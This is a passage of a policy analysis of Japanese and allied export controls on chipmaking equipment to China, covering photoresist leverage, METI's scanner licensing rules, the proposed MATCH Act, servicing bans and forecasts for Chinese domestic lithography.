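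China makes very little of its own photoresist. AI Futures Project put Chinese producers' share at below 1% for both 248 nm and 193 nm resist in June 2026. A month later, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gave the same figure for immersion resist. Fabs also tune their processes to a particular resist, so they would have to requalify a Chinese substitute much as they would a new scanner.

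Coater/developers, the resist-processing tools that Khan calls tracks, usually stand next to the scanner and pass wafers back and forth with it, because the acid reaction goes wrong if a wafer waits too long or picks up traces of chemicals from the air. Estimates of Tokyo Electron's share of this market are also around 90%. The company also sells etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and its business in China is far larger than Nikon's. The Select Committee on the CCP found that in 2024 it sold $1.23 billion of equipment to Chinese firms already under American restrictions. That is more than the revenue of Nikon's whole Precision Equipment division in the year to March 2026, about $1.1 billion.

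DUV scanners also need a laser that produces light of exactly the right wavelength. The two main suppliers are Japan's Gigaphoton and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. Parts of the laser wear out and need regular replacement, so a supplier can affect a scanner long after it is sold. But Japan could not cut China off alone, because Cymer could take over at least some of the business.

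Of these products, resist gives Japan the most leverage. A ban on scanners, coater/developers or lasers would mainly stop fabs from expanding, at least until the machines they own needed parts. Fabs use up resist every day, and it keeps for only months, so stockpiles would give them limited time. Cutting off resist would affect all the immersion scanners already in China, as well as Chinese-made ones for as long as they depended on Japanese resist.

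But resist is hard to restrict selectively. A fab can use similar 193 nm resists for AI chips and for 28 nm car chips. If Japan cut off only the fabs that make AI chips, other fabs could pass bottles of resist on to them, which is much easier than moving a scanner. If Japan cut off all of China, it would stop a large part of the country's ordinary chip production and give Beijing a strong reason to retaliate and to build a domestic resist industry whatever the cost.

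Japan therefore has more leverage through these products than through Nikon, but using it would be costly. The Select Committee on the CCP reports that the $1.23 billion was about 21% of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue, which implies total sales there of nearly $6 billion. Nikon sold only three immersion scanners worldwide in two years, so Japan would lose very little by keeping them out of China.

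## What do Japan's export rules restrict, and would a wider allied ban work?

Japan has required a licence to export Nikon's modern immersion scanners since July 2023. The requirement grew out of an understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands that January. The United States had restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022 without waiting for its allies, and those companies risked losing Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese rivals. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, people who knew the terms said the allies had agreed to stop their companies from taking over the sales American firms had to give up, and to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China. The three governments kept the details secret, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

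### What the 2023 rule covers

In 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list of goods that need an export licence. According to METI's summary, eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Only one of the four lithography entries concerns DUV scanners. The other three cover coater/developers for EUV resist, the thin films that protect EUV photomasks, and the machines that make those films. Khan had suggested restricting Japan's most advanced coater/developers, but a control on the EUV type has little effect on fabs that have no EUV scanners.

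METI's 2023 ordinance used a single test for DUV scanners. A scanner needed an export licence if its wavelength in nanometres, multiplied by 0.25 and divided by its numerical aperture, was 45 or less. This is the resolution formula with k₁ at its physical limit of 0.25. The result is about 36 for an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 and about 52 for a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93. A 193 nm scanner needed a licence only if its aperture was at least 1.07, which no dry lens can reach.

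An older entry on the same list uses 0.35 instead of 0.25. The best immersion scanners score 50 under that entry, so it doesn't cover them. This seems to conflict with Khan's 2021 statement that international control lists already covered immersion scanners.

In September 2024, METI narrowed the newer entry so that a scanner now needs a licence under it only if its same-machine overlay (the error when one scanner prints both layers) is also 2.4 nm or less. In its slides on the revision, METI said the aim was a level playing field with other countries' controls. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese non-profit that advises exporters, had asked for an overlay limit during the April 2023 consultation. A CISTEC guide from April 2026 still lists both limits.

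This entry covers Nikon's best immersion scanner, the S636E. Layers printed on two different S636Es align to within 2.1 nm, and layers printed on a single scanner normally align at least as well. The S621D is probably covered too, because Nikon measured 1.9 nm on a single machine in 2012. Some older immersion models may not be covered, which could matter for refurbished machines. The entry doesn't cover any of Nikon's dry or i-line scanners.

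### How METI licenses exports to China

The rule does not name China. METI said it aims to keep the equipment out of military use, and the controls apply regardless of destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. China is treated differently through the licence procedure. Exporters need individual approval for China but can use simplified procedures for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

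*Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) describes one exception, under which an exporter that has a continuing relationship with a particular Chinese buyer can apply for a bulk licence for repeated sales to that buyer. The ordinance defines which machines need a licence but not when METI should refuse one, so its effect on China depends on METI's decisions in individual cases.

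### The 2025 additions

Another revision took effect on 28 May 2025. Several additions in METI's slides on the 2025 revision bear directly on DUV multipatterning:

- equipment that brings an immersion scanner within the resolution and overlay limits, or that raises the hourly output of a listed scanner by at least 1%
- certain tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- software for designing or making chips with multipatterning, and for working out the patterns on DUV photomasks
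- nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it, if their overlay is 4 nm or less

The first addition matters because Chinese fabs have been upgrading their older ASML scanners. METI's slides apply it only to equipment that improves both precision and output, but the April 2026 guide applies it to equipment that improves either, so a device that only speeds up a listed scanner now needs a licence.

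### Countrywide and buyer-specific controls

The Dutch and American controls ban sales of the best immersion scanners to all of China, but ban sales of less advanced ones only to particular buyers, so other Chinese firms can still buy them. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes this gap as the main weakness of the whole policy.

The American rules of October 2022 already worked this way. As CSIS explains, they required a licence to send any fab in China 11 types of equipment that are useful only for advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse a licence if the fab was Chinese-owned. Equipment that suits both old and new chips needed a licence only if the fab made advanced chips. SMIC's 14 nm plants therefore lost access to such equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy it. But an immersion scanner bought for 28 nm chips can also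 print 7 nm ones, so the control works only if officials know what each plant makes and where its machines end up.

Tom's Hardware reported that the Dutch government later extended its licence requirement to simpler immersion lithography machines. But AI Futures Project noted in June 2026 that China could still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. CNAS found that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

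On paper, Japan's rule does not have this gap, because every immersion scanner within the limits needs a licence, whoever in China is buying it. In its general comments on the 2023 draft, CISTEC praised METI for listing specific equipment instead of adopting an American-style control on end use, which does not limit the items it covers. METI could still recreate the gap by approving sales to a memory maker and refusing them to SMIC, and Nikon's recent sales are too small to show what METI would do. Japan keeps a separate list of foreign organisations whose purchases of dual-use goods get extra scrutiny. About 110 of them were Chinese in early 2025 (Negishi, 2025, *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech*).

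| | Immersion scanners covered | Buyers in China | Servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Those within the resolution and overlay limits | All need a licence | Parts and some software need a licence; repair work is unclear |
| Netherlands | Best models, and some simpler ones | All for the best models; particular buyers for others | ASML still provides it |
| United States | Best models, and some simpler ones | All for the best models; particular buyers for others | Parts and expertise follow the same rules as machines |
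| Proposed MATCH Act | All | All | Banned in at least one version |

Japan's rules are only partly clear on servicing. The 2023 ordinance covers parts and accessories for listed machines, and METI's summary also lists the software that runs the machines. Nakagawa and colleagues write that technology for using the machines needs a licence too. That could include repair instructions, but METI's summary mentions only technology for designing or making the machines. A Nikon engineer who takes a new part to a Chinese fab would therefore need a licence for the part, but perhaps not for the repair.

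According to James, ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could service most of its machines in China but could not use American spare parts that fall under export controls.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would close the gap. According to James's July 2026 description, the House bill would ban selling or servicing immersion scanners anywhere in China. It would also name the Chinese companies SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC in law as restricted firms.

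Allies would have 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they did not, Washington could restrict foreign-made machines because they contain American technology, software or components. This fallback resembles the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. CNAS had suggested using that rule if diplomacy failed, but called its use against unwilling allies "an extreme measure".

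The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April, and its supporters have since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) recorded in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill by mid-October. In late November, @lithos_graphein wrote that the Act was attached to the Senate's version, with the ban on servicing included. This differs from James's earlier account of the House bill, so the servicing ban may not survive in the final text. On 5 December, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was still trying to include the Act before its year-end recess.

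The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the United States should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. If the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to apply it. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan, which 葉 cites, estimates that the restrictions would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

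Japan's position is harder to judge, because 葉 lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies under pressure but reports no response from the Japanese government. Japan followed the American rules within nine months in 2023 and has revised its list twice since, so it may prefer adjusting its own rules to having the United States apply American rules to Japanese companies. Restrictions on the five Chinese firms could cost Japan far more than a ban on Nikon's immersion scanners, because they would also affect Tokyo Electron.

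### Chinese pressure on Japan

*China Warns Japan over Tighter Export Controls on Chips* (TMTPost, 2025) cites a late 2024 Bloomberg report that senior Chinese officials had threatened "severe economic repercussions" if Japan limited the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment. When Japan published its draft additions to the export controls in early 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond.

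China's later measures against Japan show how it might respond, though Beijing gave other reasons for them. In June 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list, citing Japanese militarism (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*). In September it began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Shin-Etsu and other Japanese producers. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes this as a provisional anti-dumping measure. The deposits also raise costs for Chinese fabs that use the Japanese product, so Beijing seems willing to accept some harm to its own chip industry.

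### Would a sales ban speed up Chinese scanners?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a financial reason to say so, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

Like Gregory Allen, CNAS replies that China was seeking independence anyway. This answers only part of Dassen's objection. Chinese toolmakers have had government support for years, but have lacked fabs willing to use their machines. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. An ASML scanner gives higher yields and processes more wafers, so a fab that can buy one has little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. A complete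 ban would remove that choice and give the domestic supplier the production experience it needs.

But existing controls have already created some of this demand. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since September 2025, and Hua Hong and CXMT are also due to receive early machines. A wider ban would probably add customers and make the existing ones more committed, but the effort is already under way.

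### Would ending service disable the machines or give them away?

Supporters of a servicing ban expect China's existing scanners to deteriorate without maintenance. CNAS cites an unnamed expert who says ASML must maintain its machines about every six months, and CNAS concludes that China's scanners would degrade significantly within a year of a ban. With continued servicing, the machines could last 30 years.

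@lithos_graphein expects the opposite result. Once ASML left, Chinese toolmakers could take over the maintenance of about 350 scanners, worth more than $25 billion, and study them part by part. They could also access machine data that even the fabs cannot see, which ASML uses to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein thinks this data would let a Chinese company build the scanners that the controls now keep out.

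Part of this risk already exists, because China can take apart machines it owns. AI Futures Project reports that China's EUV prototype contains parts from older ASML scanners. Ending service would make this easier, because fabs would no longer risk losing ASML's support by opening a machine. China would gain more from the hidden data, but @lithos_graphein does not show how easily Chinese engineers could extract and use it.

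The prediction of rapid decay is also uncertain. Fabs could keep some scanners running by stripping others for parts. If a third of the 270 ASML machines capable of 7 nm production stopped working every year, 80 would remain after three years, about six times the 13 needed to meet Huawei's 2026 target under the harsh assumptions. But overlay might worsen well before a machine stopped, and 7 nm yields would fall before those of older chips.

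The case for a sales ban is therefore stronger than the case for a servicing ban, because its main effect, fewer new scanners, is nearly certain. A servicing ban could reduce AI chip output sooner, but only if Chinese engineers fail to keep a small fraction of the existing scanners accurate. It would also give them more reason and opportunity to learn how to do so.

### When will China's own scanners be ready?

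Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, is reportedly making China's first domestic immersion scanners. Reuters identified the company through a single unnamed source. It had about $1 billion in registered capital and appears to have absorbed engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, the company whose scanner SMIC has been testing. James reports that it is expected to produce five machines in 2026, less than 4% of ASML's immersion output.

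These machines are not evidence that China is close to replacing ASML at 7 nm. Yuliangsheng's prototype was for 28 nm chips, and AI Futures Project expects the 2027 model to resemble a scanner that ASML shipped in 2009. Aishengna would also need coater/developers, resist and lasers, and Chinese suppliers trail in all three.

AI Futures Project's range of 2032–2038 is for something harder: domestic machines that can make 7 nm chips in large-scale commercial use. It comes from two comparisons with the global industry:

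- Thirty years passed between Nikon's first DUV machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032.
- Twenty-seven years passed between ASML's first 248 nm scanner in 1991 and the same TSMC milestone. Adding 27 years to SMEE's first 248 nm scanner in 2011 gives 2038.

The midpoint is 2035. The method has weaknesses. SMEE started almost from nothing, whereas ASML inherited research from Philips, and Aishengna may not follow SMEE's path. China also has advantages that ASML lacked, including stolen trade secrets, a $48 billion state fund whose targets include lithography, and AI systems that can help with software and simulation.

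Other forecasts are earlier partly because they describe easier milestones. Dylan Patel's forecast of fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 does not require them to make 7 nm chips in volume. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry group, made a vaguer forecast, telling Zhang that domestic lithography equipment would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Optimists about China's progress also give more weight to recent prototypes and government support, while AI Futures Project starts from how long ASML and its customers took to turn working machines into reliable production. SMEE's history supports that caution, since it built a prototype dry 193 nm scanner in 2011 but never achieved sustained commercial sales.

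These dates largely determine what a sales ban could achieve. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. If China bought 20% of that number each year, matching its share of ASML's total sales, it would get 26 a year. That is probably too low, because total sales include EUV machines, which China can't buy. At 26 a year, a ban from the start of 2027 would keep 78 scanners out of China by 2030, or 208 by 2035, compared with the 343 it already has.
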